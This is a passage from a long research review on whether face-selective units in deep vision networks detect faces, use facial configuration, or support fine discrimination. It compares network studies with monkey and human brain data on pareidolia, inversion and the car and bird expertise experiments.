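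Van Dyck and Dobs also trained classifiers to identify 100 people, using the same number of units from each group. In the middle and late layers, face-selective and mixed-selective units did better than body-selective and non-selective ones. Lado and Dobs's earlier study of selectivity measures lacked this comparison, which shows that units chosen for preferring faces also carry more information about identity. For recognising body parts, the body-selective and mixed-selective units did better. Van Dyck and Dobs did not lesion the units, so it isn't clear whether the network uses this information.

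A mixed-selective unit could respond to features that faces and bodies share, such as bare skin. It could also be selective for people, which is a category in its own right. The fLoc images alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

van Dyck and Dobs (2026), in *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, approached this question by testing many more categories. Their conference abstract covers hundreds of object categories, which three people viewed in a scanner. For each category, the researchers measured how strongly it engaged selective features in the brain, and then did the same in networks. They tried to predict these scores from properties of the objects, derived from people's behaviour. A few mostly semantic properties, meaning properties related to what an object is, explained selectivity in the human brain. In the networks, the explanation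 required a larger number of mostly visual properties.

If this result holds up in more than three people, the feature-space account may be right about image networks and incomplete for the brain.

### Face neurons in monkeys

The most direct test of this view is to predict responses to faces from responses to non-face objects. Vinken and colleagues (2023) recorded from face-selective neurons in monkeys viewing 447 faces and 932 non-face objects. They could predict how face-selective a neuron was from its responses to the non-face objects alone. They also found, as Prince and colleagues report, that networks trained on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses better than networks trained only on faces.

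*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, complicates this view. Yuelin Shi, Doris Tsao and their collaborators recorded from two face patches in the inferotemporal cortex, the part of a monkey's brain most involved in recognising objects, while monkeys looked at more than a thousand faces and 1,392 objects. The researchers described each image by 60 features taken from AlexNet and fitted two tuning directions for each neuron, one from its responses to objects and one from its responses to faces. If a neuron uses a single code for both faces and objects, the two directions should match.

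Averaged over the whole response, the object and face directions didn't match. The object directions consistently pointed toward the part of the feature space where faces lie, while the face directions pointed in many different directions. The researchers found the reason by dividing the response into 20-millisecond steps. The two directions agreed from about 50 to 100 milliseconds after an image appeared. The face direction then changed in less than 20 milliseconds, while the object direction stayed the same throughout. In the two main dimensions of the feature space, the face direction reversed in 62% of the neurons in one patch and 57% in the other.

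In Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, Shi compares a neuron's code to a ruler that gives different weights to different features. In Shi's example, the early ruler has weights of 3 and 4 and gives 6.3 for Anna and 6.1 for Ben. If the weights then become −3 and −4, with a constant of 12, the responses become 5.7 for Anna and 5.9 for Ben. The order reverses because the features that earlier made an image face-like now lower the response.

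The neurons also became sensitive to new features that distinguish one face from another. With a large enough group of neurons, the researchers could identify faces more accurately from the late responses than from the early ones. They conclude that the neurons first help detect a face and then help identify it.

The early response supports the feature-space account because one direction describes both faces and objects, but the late response counts against it because no single direction can describe both. The switch between them supports the category account, because the presence of a face seems to trigger it, not the strength of the response. Animal bodies without visible heads produced stronger responses than some faces but didn't cause a switch, while some degraded faces caused one despite producing weak responses. The effect is a matter of degree, though, since it was variable for dog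 faces and weak for objects that look like faces.

The late code also gives the strategy account some support, because it is suited to telling similar items apart. But the monkeys only had to look at the pictures and had not been trained to distinguish individual objects. Many neurons outside the face patches also changed their code for the images they preferred, though less consistently. Researchers could usefully test whether monkeys trained to recognise individual objects develop a clear switch in code for those objects.

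A unit in a feedforward network can't switch in this way, because its weights are fixed. When the researchers applied their analysis to AlexNet's units, the face and object directions matched. Selective units in such networks may therefore model only the first tenth of a second of a face neuron's response. A feedforward network could still detect a face in one layer and identify it in a later one, but it would need different units for each task. Networks with feedback are a better place to look for a switch. The researchers found that a simple feedback network, in which units suppress each other, can reverse its tuning.

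### Single units or directions across many units

A tuning direction can span several units, and their combined response can be face-selective even when no single unit is. Suppose unit A responds with 6 to faces, 6 to houses and 2 to cars, and unit B with 6 to faces, 2 to houses and 6 to cars. A localizer would reject both because neither prefers faces to every other category. But their summed response is higher for faces (12) than for houses or cars (8 each).

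*Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar mixture in a network trained to identify people. Across the 512 units in its top layer, identity explained on average 69% of the variation in a unit's response, while gender and viewpoint each explained less than half of one percent. Yet the researchers could use all 512 units together to predict gender correctly 91% of the time and the angle of the head to within about 7 degrees. Identity, gender and viewpoint lay along largely separate directions in the layer, although every unit mixed all three. Parde and colleagues conclude that one can't interpret such a network from its single units. Their network processed only faces, so the study doesn't show whether faces and objects mix in the same way.

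In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) turn this idea into a test. They search for a way to rewrite a layer's outputs so that one block of numbers serves one function and another block serves a second. The strictest version only allows sorting the units into blocks. A looser version allows rotating the space of outputs, so that each new number is a mixture of units. The loosest version also allows limited stretching and skewing.

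In one type of recurrent network trained on several cognitive tasks, Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that have nothing in common. Silencing blocks of units produced no double dissociation between the tasks (a score of 0), but silencing blocks of mixtures of units did, with scores of 0.37 after rotation and 0.47 in the loosest version of the method. In an image network, they tried to separate the content of a picture from its artistic style. Sorting the units barely separated the two. In the loosest version, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block did. They did not test faces or lesion the image networks.

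Given these results, faces may still have a separate mechanism even if silencing the face-selective units also impairs object recognition, because that mechanism could be spread across units with mixed selectivity.

Prince and colleagues give a reason to keep studying single units. In networks like AlexNet, each unit outputs 0 when its result is negative. A rotation changes which results are negative, so it changes what the next layer receives, even if a readout could extract the same information before and after. They also found that a readout could recognise a category without using all the units. When they penalised the readout for using many connections, 85% of its weights fell almost to zero, but accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point.

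It is also easier to find a direction that separates images by chance than a unit that does. A layer with 4,096 units has so many dimensions that some direction will usually separate any half of the 1,584 fLoc images from the other half, even if the researcher picks the halves at random. Finding a "face direction" therefore means little until it also separates faces from other objects in new images and removing it impairs face recognition. The same standard applies to units, but a chance match is less likely because a researcher has only 4,096 of them to choose from.

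### Replies from the category account

Supporters of the category account can accept much of this evidence and still deny that it settles what the units do, because where a unit's preference comes from is a separate question from how the network uses it. General learning might produce a mechanism that serves only faces. Prince and colleagues take a position close to this, arguing that face-selective units are part of a feature space shared with everything else, but that only a small set of units is critical for recognising any one category. When they silenced face-selective units in the early layers, the response to faces in a later layer fell much more than the response to other categories, which suggests that faces take a partly separate route through the network.

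Experience with faces also seems to add something that general features lack. The selective kernels in Xu and colleagues' deprived network had a weaker preference for faces than those in the standard network and showed no inversion effect. They also matched activity in human face regions less well, and this difference was larger in the FFA than in the occipital face area.

Recognising individual faces may be the hardest case for the feature-space account. Prince and colleagues used their network's face-selective units to predict the FFA's average response to 515 everyday photographs. The correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a network trained only to recognise people. But a network trained only on faces is at a disadvantage with pictures of streets and kitchens. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that a network might need training on faces to account for the FFA's responses to different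 faces, and they cite work by Dobs and colleagues in which object-trained networks failed to recognise individuals. But they also cite Grossman and colleagues' recordings from 33 patients, in which an object-trained network matched the brain better than a face-trained one even when every picture was a face.

The feature-space account also risks fitting almost any result, because with thousands of features available, a researcher can nearly always find some mixture shared by the images that most strongly activate a unit. If only faces have that mixture, calling the unit a feature detector rather than a face detector makes little practical difference. The account is informative when researchers can use it to predict, in advance, that a particular non-face will activate the unit or that a particular face will not. Vinken and colleagues' predictions from non-face objects meet this standard for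 neurons. An equivalent test for network units would fit each unit's direction in an earlier layer's feature space using only non-face objects, then predict the unit's responses to individual faces.

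## Do face-selective units respond to parts or to their arrangement?

Researchers often test whether a unit depends on arrangement by scrambling a face. If the response drops when the eyes, nose and mouth are in the wrong places, the unit must depend on more than the parts. Because scrambling destroys the first-order arrangement, the picture no longer shows a normal face. A unit that only detects faces should therefore respond less to it, even if the unit carries no information about whose face it is.

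Changing the second-order spacing leaves a face a face. If Anna's eyes move a few millimetres further apart, they are still above her nose, so a pure face detector should respond as before. A unit that helps to tell people apart by spacing should respond differently. The table shows four units that respond equally to Anna's normal face. **All numbers are invented.**

| What the unit responds to | Anna's face | Features rearranged | Eyes moved apart | Someone else's eyes |
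|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any eye | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The layout of a face | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| The distance between the eyes in a face | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| The shape of Anna's eyes | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Rearranging the features affects the layout unit and the distance unit in the same way, so a researcher who only scrambled faces could mistake a face detector for a unit that tells people apart. Moving the eyes distinguishes the two units if the researcher compares responses pair by pair instead of averaging them. If moving the eyes closer together raised the distance unit's response to 11, its average over both changes would be 8, the same as for the original face.

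Turning a face upside down tests different things depending on the measurement. A lower average response to upside-down faces is a result about detection. *The Selectivity and Competition of the Mind's Eye in Visual Perception* (2020) describes a model FFA that shows a slight but significant decrease of this kind.

*A specialized face-processing network* (2015) measured how much the responses of a model of monkey face patches differed between people. When the faces were upside down, different people became harder to distinguish in the model's identity-selective units, but the model's earlier features showed no significant change. This result concerns discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the units lost information about parts or about spacing.

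Zhao and colleagues concluded from tests with inverted faces and face-like objects that their object-trained networks had become attuned to configural properties. Those tests only measured face detection, so the properties could all be first-order.

### Face-selective units in eight self-supervised networks

In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) measured face-selective units directly in eight ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. One network was trained with Barlow Twins, the method Prince and colleagues used, and the others with methods that shared its basic idea but differed in detail.

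To find face-selective units, Janini and Cichy used 150 images each of faces, objects and scenes. A unit became a candidate if it responded more to faces than to objects and scenes, with p < 0.001 for each comparison. With this many images, a unit needs a d′ of about 0.38 to pass each comparison.

This selection did not use images of bodies, so some candidates might have responded to people in general. To check, the researchers tested the candidates on two other localizers, including fLoc, which together included bodies, words and other symbols. In the final stage of every network, the candidates' average response was higher for faces than for every other category. These candidates made up 3.6% of the units in that stage. Candidates from earlier stages and from an untrained ResNet50 failed the check. Because the check used the average across candidates, it could have missed individual units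 that responded more to another category.

Janini and Cichy then ran 5,152 images through the networks. The images were divided into 40 conditions based on earlier studies of the FFA and of a scene-selective brain region. They also scanned 32 people viewing images from the same conditions. For each condition, they compared the average response of the networks' face-selective units with the average response of the FFA.

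Across the eight networks, the two sets of 40 averages had a mean correlation of 0.73. The FFA measurements had a reliability of 0.985, so noise in them can't explain much of the gap from a perfect correlation. Without the faces, the correlation was still 0.59, so the units also matched some of the FFA's preferences among other images. Scene-selective units matched their brain region more closely, with a correlation of 0.93.

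These correlations look better than the ones Dipani and Ratan Murty found, but the tests differ. Janini and Cichy averaged responses to many images chosen to represent each condition, whereas Dipani and Ratan Murty compared responses to individual everyday photographs. Averaging can hide differences between images within a condition.

### What the face conditions show

Janini and Cichy compared four face-related conditions with ordinary objects. The ordinary objects belonged to the same categories as the face-like objects but didn't look like faces.

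| Images | What they keep of a human face | FFA response compared with objects | Face-selective units' response compared with objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | Layout, with differently shaped parts | Higher | Higher, consistently across networks |
| Face-like objects | Layout | Higher | Higher, consistently across networks |
| Cartoon faces | Layout, in black lines | Higher | Higher in one network, lower in four |
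| Eyes alone | One region of the face | Higher | Higher in four networks, lower in three |

Eyes alone produced a stronger response in half of the networks, so the face-selective units in those networks don't need a complete layout. In the other networks, image size may have mattered. Janini and Cichy showed the eyes as a cropped region on grey, and they found that their networks performed less well than the brain with small images on a grey background.

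The cartoons had a complete layout, but most of the networks did not respond more to them than to objects. Janini and Cichy (2025), in *Brain-Aligned Category-Selective Features from Contrastive Learning*, had found the same result in a single network and concluded that its units did not generalise to simple contours. These units seem to respond to the layout only when it has natural shading or texture.

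The preference for face-like objects is weaker evidence than it appears that the units respond to the overall arrangement of parts, because a dark-spot detector would also respond more strongly to a socket that looks like a face than to one that doesn't. Distinguishing the two explanations would require objects with the same spots in a different arrangement.

The 40 conditions included more direct tests of arrangement. Besides typical faces and eyes alone, they covered faces with skin texture in place of the features, faces with the features rearranged, and upside-down faces. The article includes these conditions in the overall correlation but doesn't compare the units' responses to them separately, so it doesn't establish whether rearranging the features lowers the response, or by how much.

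Even that comparison would test only the first-order arrangement, because none of the 40 conditions changes the distances between features in an otherwise normal face. The study can show what makes a unit respond as it does to a face, but not whether the unit helps to distinguish two people who look alike.

Other conditions support the feature-space account. In every network, face-selective units responded more to round textures, such as bubbles, than to angular ones, such as metal gratings. They also responded more to round objects than to angular objects of similar real-world size. The FFA showed the same pattern. A bubble has neither facial parts nor a facial layout, so these responses must come from more general features.

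Janini and Cichy also used "texforms", distorted pictures that keep much of an image's texture and coarse form but make it unrecognisable. They asked people to name the texforms and kept only those that drew many different guesses. Face-selective units still responded more to texforms of animals than to texforms of objects, as did the FFA. The units' preference for animals therefore doesn't depend entirely on recognisable parts.

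All eight networks had the same architecture and learned from the same photographs. If they agree on a result, it doesn't depend on one training method, but different photographs or a different architecture could produce different units.

### Objects that look like faces

A power socket that looks like a face has the first-order arrangement of a face but belongs to a different category. A unit that tracks semantic category should respond to the socket as it does to other objects, while a unit that tracks layout or simpler features should respond to it partly as it does to faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports that face neurons in monkeys are more sensitive to the parts of such objects than to their face-like configuration.

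In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) asked what kind of training makes a network treat such objects as faces. Pareidolia is seeing faces in things. They compared five networks with the same VGG16 design. One was the network trained on both faces and objects, in which Dobs and colleagues had found separate kernels for each task.

They showed each network 32 faces, 32 face-like objects and 32 matching objects. For every pair of images, they measured how much the responses across a layer differed. They then correlated these differences with each of two idealised patterns, controlling for the other. In one pattern the face-like objects grouped with faces, and in the other they grouped with objects.

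In the network that identified people and named objects, the correlation peaked at 0.25 for grouping face-like objects with faces and 0.36 for grouping them with objects. In the network trained only to name objects, the peaks were 0.31 and 0.43. In the network trained only to identify people, the correlation with the face grouping never exceeded 0.12, while the correlation with the object grouping reached 0.58. Training on faces alone therefore produced the least tendency to treat face-like objects as faces, possibly because that network had seen real human faces but no objects.

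Gupta and Dobs ran the same analysis on brain recordings from 22 people, made with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, millisecond by millisecond. The grouping with faces peaked 165 milliseconds after an image appeared, with a correlation of 0.08, and the grouping with objects peaked at 255 milliseconds, with a correlation of 0.20. The brain may therefore respond to a face-like layout first and separate real faces from the imitations soon afterwards.

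To find out which parts of a picture led to the answer "face", Gupta and Dobs covered small areas and measured how the classification changed. The table gives the average importance of the "eyes" and "mouth" for that answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the network learned to do | Eyes | Mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Identify people and name objects | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Identify people | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Name objects | 0.42 | 0.64 |
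| Name objects and detect faces | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Identify people and detect objects | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Only the network that both identified people and named objects relied clearly more on the eyes for the answer "face" than for "object". People also rely most on the eyes when they see faces in things. But covering an eye removes a part and also leaves the arrangement incomplete, so this method can't show whether the network relied on the part or the arrangement. Moving the "eyes" elsewhere on the object would distinguish the two by changing the arrangement while keeping the parts.

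Gupta and Dobs measured whole layers and the networks' answers. They did not examine the face kernels separately, so their results don't show that those kernels respond to the eyes of a face-like object.

### Answers that survive without the arrangement

A network's answers may not reveal whether it uses the arrangement of parts. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) tested six vision models on face-like regions in photographs. The models classified each region as human, animal, cartoon, alien or something else. The paper also tested them on three controls: the same region cut into an 8 × 8 grid and shuffled, another part of the photograph, and a plain patch of the region's average colour.

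The study used 400 regions that people had judged to look like non-human faces. The table shows how often four of the models answered "human" when the instructions defined most of the categories as kinds of face.

| Model | Face-like region | Shuffled region | Background | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 25.0% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 59.0% | 51.5% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
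| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 86.0% | 28.2% | 31.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL answered "human" about equally often for the face-like regions, but only LLaVA-1.5 did so less often after shuffling. Qwen2-VL also answered "human" for every plain patch. Without the shuffled and plain-patch controls, both models would seem to have recognised a face-like layout.

The wording of the question also changed the result. When Chen and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, it answered "human" for 96.2% of the face-like regions and all of the shuffled ones. Its answers no longer distinguished the two kinds of picture, although its internal units might have responded to them differently.

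Shuffling small tiles is also a rough test of arrangement, because a cut can run through the middle of an eye. LLaVA-1.5 may have answered "human" less often because the parts were damaged. Janini and Cichy avoided this problem in one of their conditions by rearranging whole features.

### Changing the spacing in a face

Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested second-order spacing in two networks trained to identify people. They used front-facing photographs of 48 women. To change the spacing, they moved the eyes together or apart, or the mouth up or down, until one of the experimenters could just notice the change. To change the parts, they replaced the eyes or mouth with those of one of two other women.

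They compared opposite versions of the same face, such as Anna with her eyes moved together and Anna with her eyes moved apart, or Anna with one woman's mouth and Anna with another's. This keeps opposite changes from cancelling out in an average.

Each network produced a list of 512 numbers for a face. The researchers measured the dissimilarity between two lists as

dissimilarity = 1 − cos(u, v)

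where u and v are the lists and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Two lists that point in exactly the same direction have a dissimilarity of 0. The measure depends on the pattern across all 512 numbers and not on the response of any one unit.

Both kinds of change affected both networks, but changes in spacing had a larger effect. The size of this difference (η²) was 0.78 in one network and 0.81 in the other. An η² of 0 means the kind of change made no difference to the dissimilarity, and 1 means it explained all the variation left after accounting for the other factors. The advantage for spacing was greatest for changes to the lower half of the face.

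Spacing changes also altered the pixels more than part changes did, so the networks might only have reflected larger changes in the images. But when Strehle and colleagues calculated the same dissimilarity from the raw pixels, the η² for the difference was only about 0.11. From the pixels to the networks' final lists, dissimilarity grew for spacing changes but stayed about the same for part changes. The η² for this difference was 0.63 in one network and 0.69 in the other.

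This is good evidence that face-identification networks are sensitive to second-order spacing. It doesn't show that spacing generally matters more than parts, because a different pair of eyes or a smaller movement of the mouth could change the relative size of the two effects. Zhu and colleagues' objection to part changes also applies here.

The spacing result could also reflect sensitivity to the mouth's position in the image rather than its distance from other features, since moving the mouth changes both. Moving the whole face by the same amount would be a useful control, because it shifts the mouth without changing the spacing.

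Strehle and colleagues suggest that networks enhance spacing because identification training requires them to distinguish similar faces, and spacing helps them do so. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, since both networks had learned to identify people. Jang and colleagues' comparison with object-trained networks makes the explanation more likely, but doesn't separate the effect of identification training from that of experience with faces.

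The spacing result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that face-trained networks can hardly recognise faces from geometry alone. A network can detect that Anna's mouth has moved and still rely on skin, hair and other textures to recognise her.

The spacing result doesn't show whether face-selective units respond to parts or to their arrangement, because many units could each contribute a little to the change in the list, or a few could contribute most of it. Strehle and colleagues did not run a localizer, so we don't know whether units that prefer faces to objects are more sensitive to spacing than their neighbours.

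### How much networks differ in their use of arrangement

The answer may also vary between networks, because networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much they depend on arrangement. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) compared 86 networks in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures. Each pair used the same 16 square pieces in two different orders, which formed, for instance, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other.

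The pictures came from a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture. At each step, the model improved the picture in both arrangements at once, so that identical pieces formed two recognisable objects.

A network received credit for a pair only if it recognised both pictures:

Configural Shape Score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

With nine categories, random guessing would get both pictures right in 1 of 81 pairs, or about 1.2%. A network that used only the pieces might recognise the wolf, but it would give the same answer for the elephant and get no credit for the pair.

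| Network | Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images and text | 74.96% | 77.78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| BagNet33 | Labelled images | 61.28% | 5.5% |

SigLIP and the ViT-B/16 trained on labels have almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but SigLIP recognised more than three times as many anagram pairs. BagNet33 can only process small areas of a picture separately, so its low score suggests that a network can't solve many anagrams using the edges where two pieces meet.

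Training networks on pictures with misleading textures, where shape is the better cue, strongly increased their preference for shape over texture but barely changed their anagram scores. A network can use the shape of a wolf's ear, for example, without using the ear's position relative to the legs.

A standard ResNet50 trained on labels scored only 16.67%. Janini and Cichy's eight networks share its architecture but learned without labels, so this score may not apply to them. Still, it is risky to assume that face-selective units use arrangement the same way in a ResNet50 and in SigLIP.

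Like Jang and colleagues' letter patterns, the anagrams test large changes in layout, and each rearrangement turns one kind of object into another. A high score therefore shows that a network can use arrangement to recognise categories, but not that it can tell two wolves apart by the distance between their eyes. The scores also come from answers about whole objects, which need not activate any face-selective unit.

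### How distant parts affect each other

Most of the networks with high anagram scores are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches. The network updates its representation of each patch using information from the others, in steps called self-attention. Doshi and colleagues interfered with these steps to find which connections the high scores depend on.

Limiting each patch in DINOv2 to information from neighbours within one or two patches sharply lowered the anagram score. The effect was strongest in the middle of the network. Allowing information only from patches further away had little effect. The ViT-B/16 with the low anagram score depended less on distant patches.

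*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a conference report, separates information about a patch's position from information about its content. In networks with high anagram scores, the position information preserved the patches' spatial relationships into the deeper layers, while the content came to include information from distant patches. A network would need both properties to represent that a wolf's ear is above its legs, since information about which parts are present isn't enough.

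In *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) looked for a similar process in faces. They averaged a network's outputs for upright photographs of each person, then compared how far the outputs for upright and upside-down test photographs were from these averages. The inversion effect was clear in four face-trained networks but not in three networks without face training.

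The researchers then changed the nose in a face and measured how the network's representation of the person's identity shifted. The shift could come from the new nose itself or from its effect on the representation of nearby parts, such as the eyes. To separate these effects, they recorded each patch's output once with the original nose and once with the new one.

In the face-trained transformers, but not the object-trained ones, the changes in the surrounding patches were enough to shift the identity. The effect was much weaker for upside-down faces. This closely matches the definition of holistic processing, and it goes beyond face detection because it concerns identity. But the experiment replaced a part and did not vary the distances between parts, so the result doesn't establish sensitivity to second-order spacing.

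The weaker effect for upside-down faces may come from a lack of training on them, as in the networks of Zhao and colleagues. Training a transformer on faces in both orientations would show whether the difference disappears.

The conference report gives no sizes for these effects, and the measurements cover patches across the face, not localizer-selected units. Face-selective units could carry the influence from one part to another, or they could be in later layers and receive the result. Silencing them and repeating the nose test would distinguish these possibilities.

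## Does face-like processing carry over to other objects told apart in the same way?

If face-selective units support a strategy for telling similar items apart, a network should also use them for cars, birds or symbols that require the same strategy. *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account* (2017), a reply to Kanwisher that defends the expertise hypothesis, makes a similar prediction for people. Researchers can test this by changing the category while keeping the kind of discrimination the same.

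### The missing lesion experiment

The most direct test would lesion a network's face-selective units and compare the losses on tasks that cross category with strategy. There appears to be no published study that does this. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network should lose on each task if it has learned to identify both people and individual birds. **All numbers are invented.**

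| Account | People, parts differ | People, spacing differs | Birds, parts differ | Birds, spacing differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 40 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Strategy, fine-discrimination version | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Strategy, arrangement version | 5 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Feature-space | 40 | 40 | 15 | 15 |

The feature-space losses for birds depend on how strongly birds activate the units, so they could be anywhere from 2 to 40 points. The category account and the fine-discrimination version predict different results when birds replace people, so a researcher can compare them without varying parts and spacing. Testing the arrangement version requires varying both parts and spacing.

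In Zhao and colleagues' networks, 10% to 20% of the units just before the last layer were face units and 20% to 30% were object units, with some overlap. But the networks only had to separate faces from objects, so the overlap doesn't show whether telling people apart relies on the same units as telling other objects apart. A study of cars comes closer to testing this, because it includes lesions in a network that had learned to make fine distinctions among objects.

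### Cars

Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023), in *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*, found that a network that identifies people was a worse starting point for learning to tell cars apart than a network that recognises objects in general. An earlier conference poster with the same title, by Gupta, Kanwisher and Dobs (2022), describes the experiments. The researchers chose cars because many studies of expertise had used them and because, in their view, cars don't resemble faces. Some people would see a resemblance in the front of a car, with its two headlights above a grille, but any resemblance would have helped the face network, so it wouldn't explain the result.

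Both networks had the VGG16 design. The car photographs covered 1,109 makes and models. In the first test, the researchers left the networks unchanged and trained a support vector machine on the outputs of each network's second-to-last layer. A support vector machine is a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. It had to recognise 100 makes and models, so chance accuracy was 1%. It did better with the object network's outputs than with the other network's.

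The second test measured how well each network could learn. The researchers trained both networks further on 1,009 makes and models, adjusting every layer except the early ones. The object network again performed better after this training. Both tests measure whole networks, the first through the information in one layer and the second through the network's answers.

Kanwisher and colleagues conclude that the expertise hypothesis is computationally implausible. If general object features are a better basis for learning cars, a brain that learns efficiently would not use its face machinery for them. Cottrell uses the same kind of argument to explain Greeble learning, proposing that the region that learns a new task fastest comes to perform it. Cottrell's models predict that this will be the face region, while the car networks predict that it will be the object region.

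The difference in training probably explains much of this disagreement. Joyce and Cottrell's non-expert networks learned to sort images into only four kinds, so their training did little to encourage a wide range of features. Object networks like VGG16 usually learn hundreds of kinds, some of which look alike. Breadth of training and level of discrimination therefore favor different networks. A network trained to identify individuals from many categories might do better on cars than either network in this study, and that would support the fine-discrimination version.

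The cars may also have been more familiar to the object network. If its training images included trucks or buses, it had already learned about wheels and windscreens. That would help it tell cars apart, but wouldn't show that general features are better than face features for fine discrimination in general.

### Lesions in a network that learned cars

A brain learns about faces and objects together, so a network trained only on faces is an imperfect model of the FFA. Gupta and colleagues therefore started with the network that Dobs and colleagues had trained on both, and trained it further to distinguish cars. They then removed either the 20% of kernels that mattered most for faces or the 20% that mattered most for objects.

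Removing the face kernels harmed car recognition less than removing the object kernels did. The 20% of kernels that mattered most for cars included more object kernels than face kernels, along with some "redundant" kernels, which had presumably mattered little for either original task.

This result partly answers the objection that the original network's "face kernels" were kernels for fine discrimination in general. If they were, learning to tell cars apart should have relied mostly on them. The network relied more on its object kernels, which favours the category account over the fine-discrimination account.

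The car task may still rely partly on face kernels, even if removing them causes a smaller loss than removing object kernels. Suppose a layer has 500 kernels and the researchers select the top 100 for faces and the top 100 for cars. If the two selections are unrelated, they will share about 20 kernels. An overlap of 35 would mean that the car task reuses face kernels more often than chance, even if it reuses object kernels more often still, while an overlap of 5 would mean that it reuses face kernels less often than chance. Removing random kernels would provide a similar baseline for the lesions.

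The researchers also chose kernels by their importance for a task rather than with a localizer, so the kernels that respond most strongly to faces could play a different role in recognising cars.

Finally, the car task is coarser than telling one person from another, because many cars share a make and model. It is still finer than telling cars from chairs.

### Birds

Birds can be told apart by species or as individuals, so they can be used to test both levels of discrimination. Yovel, Grosbard and Abudarham (2023), in *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption*, used them to find out when a network develops a face-like inversion effect. They had noticed that both sides of the debate about human perception treated a large inversion effect for objects of expertise as evidence that faces and those objects share a mechanism, although two separate mechanisms could produce the same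 effect.

The researchers began with a VGG16 network that had learned 500 classes of inanimate objects. They then trained copies of it on different categories, adjusting every layer. In the first comparison, each copy learned to recognize 260 kinds of object, 260 bird species or 260 individual people. The training set had 300 photographs of each kind of object and each person, and an average of 151 of each bird species.

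Photographs of only 30 individual birds were available, so for the second comparison the researchers trained four networks on 30 classes each, with 100 photographs per class. One network learned to distinguish kinds of object, one bird species, one people and one individual birds.

To measure recognition, the researchers showed each network pairs of new photographs, with both photographs from the same class in half the pairs and from different classes in the rest. They then calculated how similar the second-to-last layer's outputs were for the two photographs in each pair. A good network should give higher similarities when both photographs show the same bird than when they show different birds.

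The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-class pair has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen different-class pair. Suppose two same-class pairs have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, and two different-class pairs have similarities of 0.8 and 0.4. The same-class pair has the higher similarity in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect performance is 1. The inversion effect is the drop in AUC when the photographs are upside down.

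The table gives the size of this drop in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), when each network was tested on its own category.

| What the network learned to recognise | 260 classes | 30 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of object | 2.53 | 1.84 |
| Bird species | 2.67 | 2.93 |
| People | 5.94 | 7.34 |
| Individual birds | Not tested | 4.79 |

The networks that recognised individuals had much larger inversion effects than the others. The drop in AUC did not differ significantly between people and individual birds, although *d* was higher for people. Both can be true because *d* also depends on how much the results vary.

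The researchers trained one network for each combination of category and number of classes, then divided its 3,000 test pairs into 30 batches. The standard deviations measure variation between these batches, so a large *d* means that the inversion effect was consistent from one batch of pictures to the next. It doesn't show how much the effect would differ between networks trained from different starting weights.

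The bird networks may differ in more than the level of discrimination. Photographs of one bird are likely to resemble each other more than photographs of one species, which may include birds of different ages and sexes. A network trained on less varied photographs could become more dependent on the usual orientation, whether or not it has to identify individuals.

### What the bird effect means

The inversion effect for faces appeared only in the network trained on faces, and the effect for individual birds appeared only in the network trained on birds. Yovel and colleagues conclude that a specialised mechanism for birds can produce a face-like effect without any contribution from face processing.

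This result is a good argument against inferring a shared mechanism from a shared effect. It is much weaker evidence that faces and birds use separate mechanisms when one network learns both. Each of these networks specialised in one category, so it could not share units between two expert skills. The effects may also be missing for other categories because accuracy on upright images was already low. A network that can hardly tell upright birds apart has little accuracy to lose when the birds are upside down.

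Yovel and colleagues acknowledge that training on separate categories is artificial. They cite the separate face and object kernels in Dobs and colleagues' network as evidence that specialisation also develops during joint training. The lesions in the car network are more relevant because that network had also learned fine distinctions among cars.

Yovel and colleagues describe the inversion effect as a form of overfitting, in which the network becomes so specialised for fine differences between upright items that it generalises poorly to upside-down ones. They also cite work, including the car study, in which a face network needed retraining in more layers than an object network to reach similar accuracy on a new fine-grained task. On this view, learning to identify individuals makes a network's features less useful for other categories, whereas Cottrell found the opposite with Greebles.

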